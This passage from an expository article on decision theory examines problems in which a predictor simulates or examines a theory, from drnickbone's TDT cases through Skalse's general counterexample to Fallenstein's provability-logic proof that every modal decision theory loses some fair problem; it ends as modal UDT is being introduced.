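A TDT agent earns $999,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in the simulated version, so CDT would come out ahead overall only if the simulated version were more than 999 times as common. The ten-box problem is worse for TDT. A TDT agent earns $900,000 less than a CDT agent on average, so CDT would come out ahead if that problem were more than about 1.11 times as common as Newcomb's.

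The comparison with EDT is closer. EDT agents also take one box in Newcomb's problem, so TDT agents do no better there. TDT agents can make up for what they lose when a predictor simulates TDT only in problems such as the smoking lesion, where EDT agents give up $1,000.

Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how often any of these problems would arise. One commenter argued that, because of this uncertainty, an agent should not be permanently committed to one formal theory and should be able to keep thinking about decision theory as people do. The rarer the problems are, the less they lower a theory's average performance, but a theory that loses in even one fair problem is not unbeatable.

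### Simulating CDT or TDT with equal chance

In a follow-up post of May 2012, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone reviewed some of these replies and gave versions of the problems that don't mention TDT. In one, the predictor draws a program at random from a stated distribution over the source code of possible agents, simulates it, and fills the opaque box if the program takes one box. A TDT agent then takes one box as long as more than one in a thousand of the programs choose as it does. Agents whose choices aren't linked to the simulated program in this way can take both boxes and get $1,000 more.

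In the simplest case, the predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. It tells the real agent about this procedure, but not how the coin landed.

| | TDT agent takes one box | CDT agent takes both | TDT agent, if it took both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor simulates TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor simulates CDT | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
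| Average | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |

(Forum comments on this version print $500,500 for one average or the other, which is a slip.)

It is hard to argue that the predictor singles out TDT, because it is just as likely to simulate CDT. The TDT agent still earns $1,000 less on average than the CDT agent. It can't do better by taking both boxes as the CDT agent does, because the opaque box would then always be empty and both agents would get $1,000.

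A defender of TDT replied in the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT* that the CDT agent is still making a mistake and merely pays less for it than the TDT agent does. To see why, suppose the predictor is equally likely to simulate either of two theories. The average earnings of a theory's followers depend on what both theories recommend:

| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
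|---|---|---|
| This theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers earn $499,000 more if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. By taking both boxes, CDT agents cost themselves $499,000 and TDT agents $500,000, so the CDT agents finish $1,000 ahead.

So the TDT agent does as well as it can, and the CDT agent doesn't, yet the CDT agent is richer. One commenter concluded that these problems have in common that one agent's best possible result is worse than another's, not that they are unfair. Excluding all such problems as unfair might make an unbeatable theory possible, but only by ruling out every problem in which an agent could do its best and still lose.

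The equal-chance version still names two theories, so an EDT agent could take both boxes and average $501,000 with no risk that the predictor had simulated it. Replacing the names with a neutral description may not help much. One critic of the follow-up objected that a phrase such as "the theory most agents will use" can pick out TDT as precisely as its name does.

### Knowing what the rival chose

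Another defence is that the winner in these problems has done more computing. To find the money in the ten-box problem, a CDT agent has to work out what a TDT agent would do and then take a further step, so it has to think for longer than the TDT agent. We wouldn't expect an agent with ten years to think to match one with eleven, and losing wouldn't show that the agent with less time was less wise.

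A CDT agent can reach box 1 by this reasoning, but an agent that follows a card reading "take box 1" also wins the million every time, without any reasoning. In the simulated Newcomb problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to know anything about TDT. The rivals make choices that happen to fit the problem, and they may do much less computing than the TDT agent.

A better form of the defence is based on information instead of effort. In a later discussion of a formal version of these problems, a commenter proposed a weaker standard of optimality. A theory meets it if its followers can do at least as well as a competing agent in a fair problem once they learn what that agent chooses. The commenter thought that UDT, which one-boxes for much the same reasons as TDT, should meet this standard, and that essentially no other theory would.

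The standard deals with the ten-box problem as drnickbone described it, because a real UDT agent that is told a CDT agent takes box 1 can take box 1 too. The same approach deals with the agent that follows a card. But it works only because the simulated agent doesn't get the same message. If the predictor gave the message to both the real and the simulated UDT agent, the real agent's chance of winning would again be the smallest of its ten probabilities. It would do best to pick at random, the money would go into box 1, and knowing that the CDT agent had taken box 1 wouldn't help.

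The commenter who proposed the standard soon thought of a version of Newcomb's problem with this feature. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, the probability that a UDT agent would take one box after learning that a CDT agent takes both. The informed UDT agent earns $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x) on average, so it does best with x = 1 and gets $1,000,000. The opaque box is then always full, and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The UDT agent can't get the same amount by copying the CDT agent, because if it always took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and it would get $1,000.

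The commenter had also wondered whether such problems depend on sudden jumps. In the ten-box problem, a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can move the whole million from one box to another. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the chance that the box is full rises smoothly with x, and the UDT agent still loses. The CDT agent can safely take the extra $1,000 because its choice doesn't affect what the simulated UDT agent does. The real UDT agent can't get into that position, whatever it learns about its rival.

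## The general argument that every theory can be outperformed

drnickbone's problems were aimed at TDT, which leaves room for some other theory that no problem of this kind could defeat. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that there is no such theory. He gives a recipe that turns any decision theory X into a problem in which followers of some rival theory do better than followers of X.

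### The recipe and its three cases

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $2,000 or nothing. The agent may take either box but not both. A predictor has already worked out what X permits in this problem. It left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it if X does not. The agent knows all this. Skalse calls this problem DP(X).

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one act in every problem, which leaves three cases:

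- **X permits only the transparent box.** The opaque box then holds $2,000. Followers of X get $1,000, and followers of a theory Y that recommends the opaque box get $2,000.
- **X permits only the opaque box.** The opaque box is then empty. Followers of X get nothing, and followers of a theory Y that recommends the transparent box get $1,000.
- **X permits either box.** The opaque box is again empty. A theory Y that recommends the transparent box earns its followers $1,000. No follower of X can get more than that, and some may get less.

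Y can be as simple as a card naming one of the boxes, because it only has to beat X in DP(X) and may do badly everywhere else.

The assumption that a theory always permits at least one act excludes Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism. Ratificationism permits an act only if it still looks best to an agent who has settled on it, and in some problems no act meets this condition. Skalse notes that Andy Egan's later refinement, lexical ratificationism, always permits at least one act, so the recipe applies to it. A theory that permitted nothing in DP(X) would avoid all three cases, but it would give no advice to an agent facing an opaque box that held $2,000.

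Many theories recommend different acts to agents with different prior beliefs, so the predictor may need to know an agent's prior beliefs as well as its theory. Skalse therefore adds a prior D to the recipe. In DP(X, D), the opaque box holds $2,000 exactly when X doesn't permit agents with prior D to take it. A follower of X with a different prior might take the opaque box and get the $2,000, much as Bob beat Alice when the predictor simulated her program. But the recipe works for any prior, so it produces a problem for every follower of X.

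### Theories that permit both boxes

The argument is weakest when X permits taking either box. A follower of X who takes the transparent box for certain gets $1,000, and no rival can get more because the opaque box is empty. The argument therefore shows only that following X doesn't guarantee an unbeaten result, since X also permits taking the empty box.

Skalse acknowledges a gap here but describes it wrongly. He says a follower of X who is certain to take the opaque box would find $2,000 in it. But that box is empty by his definition whenever X permits taking it, so the follower who matches every rival is the one who takes the transparent box.

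One could close the gap by refining X into X+, which agrees with X except that it requires the transparent box in DP(X). Followers of X+ do as well as anyone in DP(X), but the predictor can work out what X+ permits and set up DP(X+), where the three cases apply again. If X+ permits both boxes there, the predictor can base a new problem on a particular follower's whole policy, including how that follower breaks ties. If the follower always makes the same choice in that problem, one of the first two cases applies.

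The recipe also depends on how the predictor treats theories that randomise. If X requires its followers to take the opaque box with a probability of 1%, it still permits taking that box, so the box is empty and they average $990. Suppose the predictor instead filled the opaque box with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability with which followers of X take it, and couldn't foresee how their randomising would turn out. They would then average $2,000p(1 − p) + $1,000(1 − p):

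| p | Follower of X | Always takes the opaque box | Always takes the transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.25 | $1,125 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.75 | $625 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

With this gentler predictor, X can avoid losing to any agent by setting p to 0.5. It would earn $125 more with p = 0.25, but an agent that always takes the opaque box would then finish $375 ahead of X. To prove that every theory loses, Skalse needs a predictor that empties the box if X permits its followers to take it at all.

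### Three rules in three problems

The following rules show how the recipe affects fixed and conditional policies:

- **S** always takes the smaller, visible amount in the transparent box.
- **O** always takes the opaque box.
- **C** takes the opaque box exactly when the theory the predictor examined refuses it. If that theory is C itself, C takes the transparent box.

The payoffs in this table are worked out from Skalse's definition:

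| Rule | DP(S) | DP(O) | DP(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| O | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| C | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

C dominates S across the three problems, because it earns $1,000 more in DP(S) and the same in the other two. It also beats O in DP(O). But O beats C by $1,000 in DP(C), where the opaque box is full because C doesn't take it. C wouldn't do better by taking the opaque box there, because the box would then be empty and C would get nothing.

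If each problem comes up once, O and C each earn $4,000, even though O's choice doesn't depend on which theory the predictor examined. C earns $1,000 more than O on each further problem aimed at a theory that permits taking the opaque box. They earn the same on problems aimed at theories that forbid it.

Suppose a fourth rule, D, copies C except that it takes the opaque box in DP(C) and the transparent box in DP(D). D earns $2,000 in DP(C), where C earns $1,000. In DP(D), C earns $2,000 and D earns $1,000. We can always design a rule that beats C in DP(C), but C then beats that rule in the rule's own problem.

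C isn't well defined for every theory. Suppose a theory X is the instruction to take whichever box C takes in DP(X). C takes the opaque box exactly when X doesn't. Since X copies C, C would have to take the opaque box exactly when C doesn't, which is impossible. If both were programs that computed the other's choice by running it, neither would finish. A conditional policy can therefore respond only to theories whose recommendations it can work out independently of its own.

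### Why a theory cannot always recommend the fuller box

In DP(X), X can't direct followers who know what it permits to the box they know holds more, though one might expect a good theory to do so. If X permitted the opaque box, they would know it was empty, so X should permit only the transparent one. If X forbade the opaque box, they would know it held $2,000, so X should permit it.

The same contradiction appears in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). An agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the certain payoff in this problem, and 0 otherwise. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program will output. Such an agent would know which option paid more and would take it, but this would contradict what it knew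 it would choose. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no agent can comply with the standard theory here. They want an agent that faces the problem repeatedly to learn to take the certain 1/2.

Their predictor always examines the agent that is choosing, so no rival can beat an agent that takes the 1/2. No agent can get the payoff of 1, because any agent that tried would get 0. Their example therefore shows that an agent can't always choose the option with the higher payoff, but not that another agent would get a higher payoff in its place. Skalse gets this stronger result by having the predictor examine the same theory even when a different agent chooses.

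Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, had already proved a similar result about an agent's expectations of itself. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The believing part gives each of n boxes a probability above zero of being chosen. As in the ten-box problem, at least one of these probabilities is no more than 1/n, and a predictor that knows them puts the reward in the lowest-numbered box for which this is true. The believing part can work out where the reward is, yet it expects the deciding part to miss it with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten boxes.

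Hoang concludes that no algorithm always makes the best choice, so nobody can use "make the best choice" as an algorithm. He explains that his theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to choose optimally, because in Hutter's framework the reward for an act can't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to perform that act. This restriction rules out Hoang's predictor, but it is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, where others can study it.

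The general argument is consistent with Sjölander's proof that one theory is optimal, because the proof does not cover every problem with a predictor. Under his "personal decision theory", each agent takes the act with the highest payoff for that agent, according to the agent's own model of the situation. Sjölander proves that imposing this theory on a whole population would give an average payoff at least as high as imposing any other. The proof assumes that the agents' models are correct and that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it leads to. Sjölander points out that Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory.

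Skalse's recipe violates the first assumption instead. If the predictor examines personal decision theory, the contents of the opaque box depend on what that theory permits, and it permits the same choices whether or not anyone follows it. Making people follow the theory therefore changes their payoffs only by changing what they do. But a follower with a correct model would know which box held more and take it, which leads back to the contradiction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this problem, so Skalse's argument doesn't refute it.

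### Whether the problem is unfair

A defender of X could exclude DP(X) as unfair, but Skalse thinks it is hard to find a principle for doing so. X's followers could have taken the better box, and followers of Y do take it. Anyone who takes a given box gets the same amount. The predictor only has to compute what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone can use X. It doesn't need to know which theory the chooser follows or forecast what the chooser will do. Two-boxers also can't excuse a loss here by saying that the winners had better options, because every agent chooses between the same two boxes with the same contents.

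Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse in a footnote to their paper on extracting money from CDT agents. They conclude that getting the highest possible payoff in all circumstances is "not a realistic desideratum" for a decision theory, because someone could pay agents simply for using a rival theory. Skalse's problem is slightly different, because agents in it are paid for their acts. Followers of a theory that recommends the transparent box in DP(X) leave with $1,000 and have paid nothing, so the theory passes Oesterheld and Conitzer's own test that followers don't give up money they could have kept.

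DP(X) meets even the strictest of Yudkowsky's conditions. It is action-determined, because its mechanism depends only on which box the agent takes and a fixed fact about X. Yudkowsky held that CDT agents are unbeatable on action-determined problems, but DP(CDT) is such a problem, and some rival does better on it. His claim can still hold if it is restricted to agents that know the payoff of each act. In DP(CDT), followers of CDT can't know these payoffs without first knowing what CDT recommends.

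Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor responds only to the decision it foresees. The predictor in DP(X) responds to X's recommendation, which forecasts the chooser's decision only if the chooser follows X. One could therefore require a fair predictor to examine the chooser. DP(X) then becomes a version of the problem with the certain 1/2. An agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000, an agent that takes the opaque box gets nothing, and S is unbeatable.

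This requirement would exclude some games that don't look contrived. In *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a forum post, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. They get what they named if the total is $10 or less, and otherwise get nothing. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is a name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.) The post compares any agent X with rocks that have a number painted on them, and considers two cases:

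- **X always names $1 against a rock marked $9.** In a game against X, the rock therefore gets $9. A follower of X who plays against X gets at most $5 on average, because the two players are in identical positions and share at most $10.
- **X sometimes names more than $1 against that rock.** It then gets nothing on those occasions, so it averages less than $1 in a game against the rock. A rock marked $1 would always get $1.

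Either way, some rock outperforms X in some game. A defender of X can avoid this conclusion only by saying that a game against another follower of X is unfair. That is awkward for supporters of LDT, who often praise it for how its followers treat one another.

Some readers of the post accepted this drawback. An LDT player might give in to an ordinary rock but not to an agent that had deliberately turned itself into one, so its response depends on how the opponent came to name $9. These readers said this dependence puts the game outside the class of fair problems. The author replied that if a theory's followers are unfair opponents, the theory shouldn't be a candidate for the best one. Another reader saw the result as a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning a proof that no method beats all others on every problem.

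*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another forum post, responds to such theorems by giving each problem a weight and comparing total scores. It considers pairs of unfair problems, such as one that pays a million dollars to CDT agents and one that pays the same to FDT agents. If the problems in each pair have equal weight, they cancel, and the fair problems decide which theory is best. The same approach would make DP(C) and DP(D) cancel when comparing C and D. But it needs a reason to weight both problems equally, and the post offers only their symmetry. One commenter added that each theory defines the best decision differently, so each comes out best by its own standard.

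### Whether the rivals face the same problem

Skalse also considers the reply that followers of X and Y don't face the same problem in DP(X), even though their boxes are identical. He distinguishes three senses in which two situations can be equivalent:

- They are **physically equivalent** if they have the same possible states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences with the same value to the agents.
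- They are **experientially equivalent** if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are **epistemically equivalent** if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Followers of X and Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations in DP(X), but not epistemically equivalent ones if they know which theories they follow. Taking the opaque box would give a follower of X evidence that X permits taking it, and so that the box is empty, but would give a follower of Y no evidence about X. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the extra money that Y's followers earn doesn't count against X.

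This requirement would also disqualify some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If agents know their own theories, an EDT agent can foresee that it will take one box and infer that the opaque box is full, while a CDT agent can foresee that it will take both and infer that the opaque box is empty. The two agents have different beliefs when they choose, so by this standard they face different problems. A one-boxer who uses this requirement to defend a theory can no longer use these agents' winnings as evidence against CDT. Two-boxers would give up much less, because they already reject that evidence.

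One-boxers could instead compare agents that can't predict their own choices. Skalse accepts that such agents might face the same Newcomb problem. But agents that don't know which theory they follow might also have the same beliefs in DP(X), which would make the comparison that counts against X fair again.

Taken literally, epistemic equivalence would rule out even simple comparisons. Suppose one agent presses a button that pays $1,000 and another presses a button that pays $10,000, and each knows beforehand which it will press. They disagree about the proposition "I will press the first button", so we couldn't say that the second agent did better at the same problem. We could avoid this by requiring agents to agree only about the facts that determine the payoffs. That would allow us to compare the agents pressing buttons, but not the EDT and CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, because they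 disagree about what is in the box.

The weaker requirement doesn't protect S either. Anyone who reads S's rule can tell that S refuses the opaque box, so followers of S and O both know that the box in DP(S) holds $2,000. The follower of S still takes the $1,000. Different beliefs can therefore excuse a theory only if its followers can't tell what is in the box without knowing what they will choose.

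### Whether the theory chose rightly anyway

A defender of X can also accept that Y's followers earn more but deny that X made a mistake. A reader of the LDT post compared the rock to a winning lottery ticket, which may still have been foolish to buy. Skalse says this comparison doesn't apply directly to DP(X), because the agent has information that logically entails what is in the opaque box, while ticket buyers don't know the winning number.

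He finds a better defence by comparing the recommendations that X could make. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque box. Recommending the transparent box is therefore the best X can do, just as TDT did as well as it could in the problems designed against it.

But Y's followers surely aren't wrong to take the opaque box and its $2,000. We would then have to say that two agents with the same boxes in front of them should choose differently because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to make this claim precise, and he suspects it means that the two agents face different problems.

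FDT offers one way to make it precise. In DP(FDT), the predictor evaluates an FDT agent's own decision function, so if that function outputs "opaque box", the box is empty. For a follower of Y, the predictor evaluates a function that isn't the agent's own, so the contents don't depend on what the agent decides. The two agents can therefore correctly reach different answers about which output is best. Skalse's suspicion still seems reasonable, because on this account the agents differ in something that affects what they can earn.

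Two-boxers can't easily use this defence for CDT. Using it means judging a recommendation by what the box would have held if the theory had recommended something else, and two-boxers reject that reasoning in Newcomb's problem because the contents are already fixed. If CDT permits only the transparent box in DP(CDT), the opaque box is full, and taking it would make the agent $1,000 richer. If CDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty, and taking the transparent one would gain the agent the same amount. In either case, by CDT's own standard, its followers should take the box it forbids. CDT can therefore give consistent advice here only to followers who don't know what it recommends.

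## The impossibility result in provability logic

In Skalse's recipe, the predictor works out what a theory permits in a problem whose payoffs depend on the answer. The recipe doesn't guarantee that an answer exists. Two rules that refer to each other's choices can contradict each other, as C and the theory that copied it did, and two programs that each run the other will never finish. The claim that every theory loses also needs a limit on what counts as a theory. Otherwise, "take whichever box holds more" might count.

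Benja Fallenstein dealt with both difficulties in November 2014, several years before Skalse wrote. Fallenstein defined agents, problems and theories as formulas in a logic of mathematical proof, so that every theory makes exactly one choice in every problem, and proved a formal version of drnickbone's argument.

### Programs that prove things about each other

The definitions come from a way of writing a decision problem as two programs. A universe program computes the outcome, and an agent program returns an act. In Newcomb's problem, the universe runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The agent can't run the universe in return, because then neither program would finish. But the agent can be given the universe's source code and search for proofs about what that code does.

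The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a small example. The universe returns 10 if the agent takes act 1, and 5 if it takes act 2. The agent takes act 1 if there is a proof that doing so makes the universe return 10, and otherwise takes act 2. The universe has to wait for the agent to finish, but the agent can finish without the universe's output, so there is no endless loop.

To take act 2, this agent must know that no proof of any length exists. No ordinary program can always find this out, so the tutorial gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers such questions correctly. Nobody could build an agent like this, but we can still work out what it would do.

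### The logic of "PA proves"

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can code statements and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what it proves. Provability logic, called GL after the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, is a simple language for such claims. It adds a box, □, to the ordinary logic of "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). The formula □A means that PA proves A. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

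The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* builds GL from ordinary propositional logic by adding two axioms and a rule:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If PA proves an implication and its first part, it proves the second part.
- □(□A → A) → □A. This is a formal version of Löb's theorem, explained below.
- Whenever GL proves A, it also proves □A.

These are enough to capture everything that PA can prove about provability in this language. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. *A primer on provability logic* recommends using this result as a shortcut, by showing that GL proves something through an argument that PA does. A computer can also check whether GL proves a given formula, though this may be very slow for long formulas.

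**Löb's theorem** is that PA proves □A → A (if PA proves A, then A is true) only if PA proves A. If PA proves only truths, as nearly all mathematicians assume, then □A → A is true for every statement A, including those for which PA can't prove it.

The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to "PA proves H". This isn't obvious, since H seems consistent with either answer. Löb showed in 1955 that PA does prove H. PA proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

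Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the proof of the theorem to an old trick for "proving" that Santa Claus exists, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable". Suppose PA proves □A → A. A standard method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence S that is equivalent in PA to □S → A. Then:

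1. If PA proves S, it proves □S → A. It also proves □S, because PA can verify any proof that exists, and so it proves A. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives it □S → □A.
2. Combining this with □A → A, PA proves □S → A.
3. That is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore □S.
4. From □S and □S → A, PA proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The statement that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

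**The fixed-point theorem** gives a condition under which a self-referential definition picks out a particular statement. The definition p ↔ ¬p fails because no statement satisfies it, and p ↔ p fails because every statement does. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every p in a formula F(p) is inside a box, there is a formula B that doesn't contain p and for which GL proves B ↔ F(B). GL proves any two such formulas equivalent, so B is unique in that sense.

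For example, p ↔ ¬□p defines a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The solution is ¬□⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The theorem also applies to several formulas defined in terms of one another, as is needed for an agent with several possible acts.

### Formal agents, problems and theories

Fallenstein's definitions use lists of formulas. In each list, GL must prove that exactly one formula is true.

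- A **universe** is a list U₁, …, Uₙ with one formula for each outcome, from best to worst. If the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, they share a formula.
- An **agent** is a list A₁, …, Aₘ with one formula for each act.
- A **decision problem** is a universe with slots a₁, …, aₘ for the agent's acts. The slots may be inside or outside boxes, because a universe can run the agent.
- A **decision theory** is an agent with slots u₁, …, uₙ for the outcomes. These slots may only be inside boxes, because an agent can't run the universe.

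The definitions rank outcomes without giving them amounts or probabilities. They also exclude any theory that permits two acts or none, the case where Skalse's argument had a gap.

When there are only two acts and two outcomes, one formula can replace each list. Let a mean that the agent takes one box, so that ¬a means it takes both, and let u mean that the better outcome occurs. A problem is then a formula P(a), and a theory is a formula T(u) in which every u is within the scope of □. If the predictor is perfect, Newcomb's problem is P(a) = a, because one-boxers get the better outcome. The reversed problem, in which two-boxers get the million, is P(a) = ¬a.

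An example of a theory in this notation comes from an agent that takes one box if PA proves that doing so gives the better outcome, and otherwise takes both. This is the agent from the tutorial with different names for its acts. Its rule is a ↔ □(a → u), and the only solution is □u, since □(□u → u) is equivalent to □u by Löb's theorem. So the theory is T(u) = □u, which takes one box exactly when PA proves that the better outcome will occur. We call this theory the prover.

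What a theory does in a problem depends on the outcome, which depends in turn on what the theory does. If A means that the theory takes one box, A has to satisfy:

A ↔ T(P(A))

Every u in T(u) is inside a box. When we replace u with P(a), every a is therefore inside a box, even if P has none. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution, and any two solutions are equivalent. So every theory makes a definite choice in every problem, and P(A) gives the outcome. The primer adds that the solution is unique even among arithmetical statements that GL can't express. So if PA proves that an oracle program's choice satisfies the same equation, the program makes the choice that the formula describes.

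In Newcomb's problem, the prover's equation is A ↔ □A, so A is Henkin's sentence. PA proves A by Löb's theorem, and the prover takes one box. In the reversed problem, the equation is A ↔ □¬A, and Schwarz's textbook shows that a sentence of this form is equivalent to □⊥. PA is consistent, so A is false, and the prover takes both boxes and again gets the better outcome. It takes both boxes only by default, because PA can't prove that it will do so without proving PA's own consistency.

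### Provably extensional problems

Fallenstein's formal version of a fair problem is a provably extensional one, for which GL proves:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Under this condition, two agents who make the same choice get the same outcome. With more than two acts, a and b are lists, and we compare them formula by formula. A problem meets the condition if all its slots are outside boxes, because propositional logic then lets us replace a with b wherever a occurs. Newcomb's problem and the reversed problem both meet the condition.

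Suppose instead that the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box, and that the agent gets the better outcome only if the box is full. This problem is P(a) = □a. One agent, with formula ⊤, always takes one box. Another, with formula ¬□⊥, takes one box if PA is consistent. Both in fact take one box, but PA proves this only of the first, so only the first gets the better outcome. This resembles the earlier case of a predictor that could analyse only short programs, except that here the limit is on what PA can prove.

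GL does allow us to swap formulas inside a box if it proves them equivalent. This doesn't apply to the two agents above, because GL can't prove ⊤ and ¬□⊥ equivalent. Extensionality is stronger because it also covers agents that merely happen to act alike.

### Building the evil problem

For any theory T, Fallenstein builds an "evil" problem that gives the better outcome to agents that don't choose as T does. Let B mean that T takes one box in this problem. The problem is then:

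P(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)

Defining the problem requires B, which itself depends on the problem. Fallenstein uses the fixed-point theorem to find B. With two acts, we can also define B directly as T(⊥). An agent that chooses as T does gets P(B) = ¬(B ↔ B), which is a contradiction whatever B is. T therefore faces a universe in which the better outcome certainly doesn't occur, and its choice there is T(⊥). Since T(⊥) has no slots, this definition isn't circular.

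The proof then has four steps:

1. **The problem is provably extensional.** B is a fixed formula that doesn't depend on who is choosing, and the slot a is outside any box.
2. **B really is what T does in this problem.** GL proves that P(B) is equivalent to ⊥, so it proves that T(P(B)) is equivalent to T(⊥), which is B. B therefore solves the equation for T's choice, and by uniqueness every other solution is equivalent to it.
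3. **T gets the second-best outcome.** T's outcome is P(B), and GL proves that P(B) is false.
4. **Another theory gets the best outcome.** Let T′(u) = ¬B. This is a legitimate theory, since it has no u outside a box (or anywhere else). Its outcome is P(¬B) = ¬(¬B ↔ B), which is always true.

The rival T′ is built to do the opposite of T, but one of the two fixed policies would also beat T.

The same method works whenever there are at least two acts and two outcomes. The problem gives the best outcome to any agent whose act differs from T's and the second-best to any agent whose act matches it. A rival can take act 2 if T takes act 1, and otherwise take act 1. The proof also works if the problem gives agents that match T the worst outcome instead.

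### The evil problem for the prover

For the prover, B is T(⊥) = □⊥, and its evil problem is P(a) = ¬(a ↔ □⊥). PA is consistent, so B is false and the prover takes both boxes in this problem.

Because □⊥ is false, an agent gets the better outcome in the evil problem exactly when it takes one box. So the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, where the prover takes one box and does as well as possible. The problems differ only in what PA can prove about them. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that the prover gets the better outcome if it takes one box. In the evil problem, the same claim amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. So the prover can lose when it can't prove what the payoffs are, even if the payoff for each act is fixed and simple.

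This table, worked out from the definitions, compares the prover with two fixed policies:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem: a | Reversed problem: ¬a | Prover's evil problem: ¬(a ↔ □⊥) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | Second-best | Best | Second-best |
| Always take one box | Best | Second-best | Best |
| Prover | Best | Best | Second-best |

Each of these problems is the evil problem for one of the theories. Newcomb's problem is the evil problem for always taking both boxes, because it rewards any agent that does something else. The reversed problem is the evil problem for always taking one box. Across the three problems, the prover dominates always taking both boxes, but neither the prover nor always taking one box dominates the other.

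We could strengthen the prover by letting it assume that PA is consistent, which changes its formula to □(¬□⊥ → u). It then takes one box in the old prover's evil problem and gets the better outcome. But the stronger prover has its own evil problem, P(a) = ¬(a ↔ □□⊥). To solve it, the prover would have to rule out that PA proves its own inconsistency, and assuming that PA is consistent isn't enough to do that.

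### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that no modal decision theory gets the best possible outcome in every provably extensional problem. It applies to every version of modal UDT, which is UDT written in provability logic so that the agent takes the act it can prove leads to the best outcome. Every evil problem meets the formal condition for fairness, so a defender of T would need some other reason to exclude it.

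The theorem depends on the rule that a theory can refer to outcomes only inside the provability operator □. Fallenstein points out that a theory receives the universe with the agent already in it, not the problem with an empty slot for the agent. If an agent had the problem, it could fill the slot with "always take one box", then with "always take both", and do whichever gave the better outcome. This procedure would be optimal in every extensional problem.

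No evil problem exists for such an agent. It would take one box exactly when P(⊤) is true, and in an evil problem P(⊤) is equivalent to ¬B, where B means that the agent takes one box. B would then be equivalent to ¬B, which is impossible. Fallenstein excludes the procedure because the question of interest is how an agent should choose when it is an ordinary part of the world rather than a component that someone can swap out.

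The theorem also doesn't cover agents that randomise, because its formulas are either true or false. One commenter noted that an agent would escape the two-act problem if it tossed coins that the universe couldn't observe. Fallenstein answered with drnickbone's ten-box problem, which defeats theories that randomise, though the proof in GL doesn't cover that problem.

Fallenstein thinks evil problems look much less damaging when we ask what would have happened if T itself had recommended the other act, instead of comparing T with a rival. T's followers would still have come second, because B would have changed too.

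For each theory there is a problem that defeats it, but no provably extensional problem defeats every theory, because in each such problem some fixed policy is unbeatable. A theory that could prove enough about a particular problem might find the right act. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival in a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and what outcome the rival gets.

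## Doing as well as possible with stronger axioms

Fallenstein followed the impossibility theorem by showing that for every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT gets the best available outcome. The versions differ only in the axioms they use in their proofs, and each gets only the second-best outcome in at least one such problem.

### Searching from the best outcome down

The prover looks for one proof, that one-boxing gives the better outcome. Modal UDT can handle any finite number of acts and outcomes. It works as follows:

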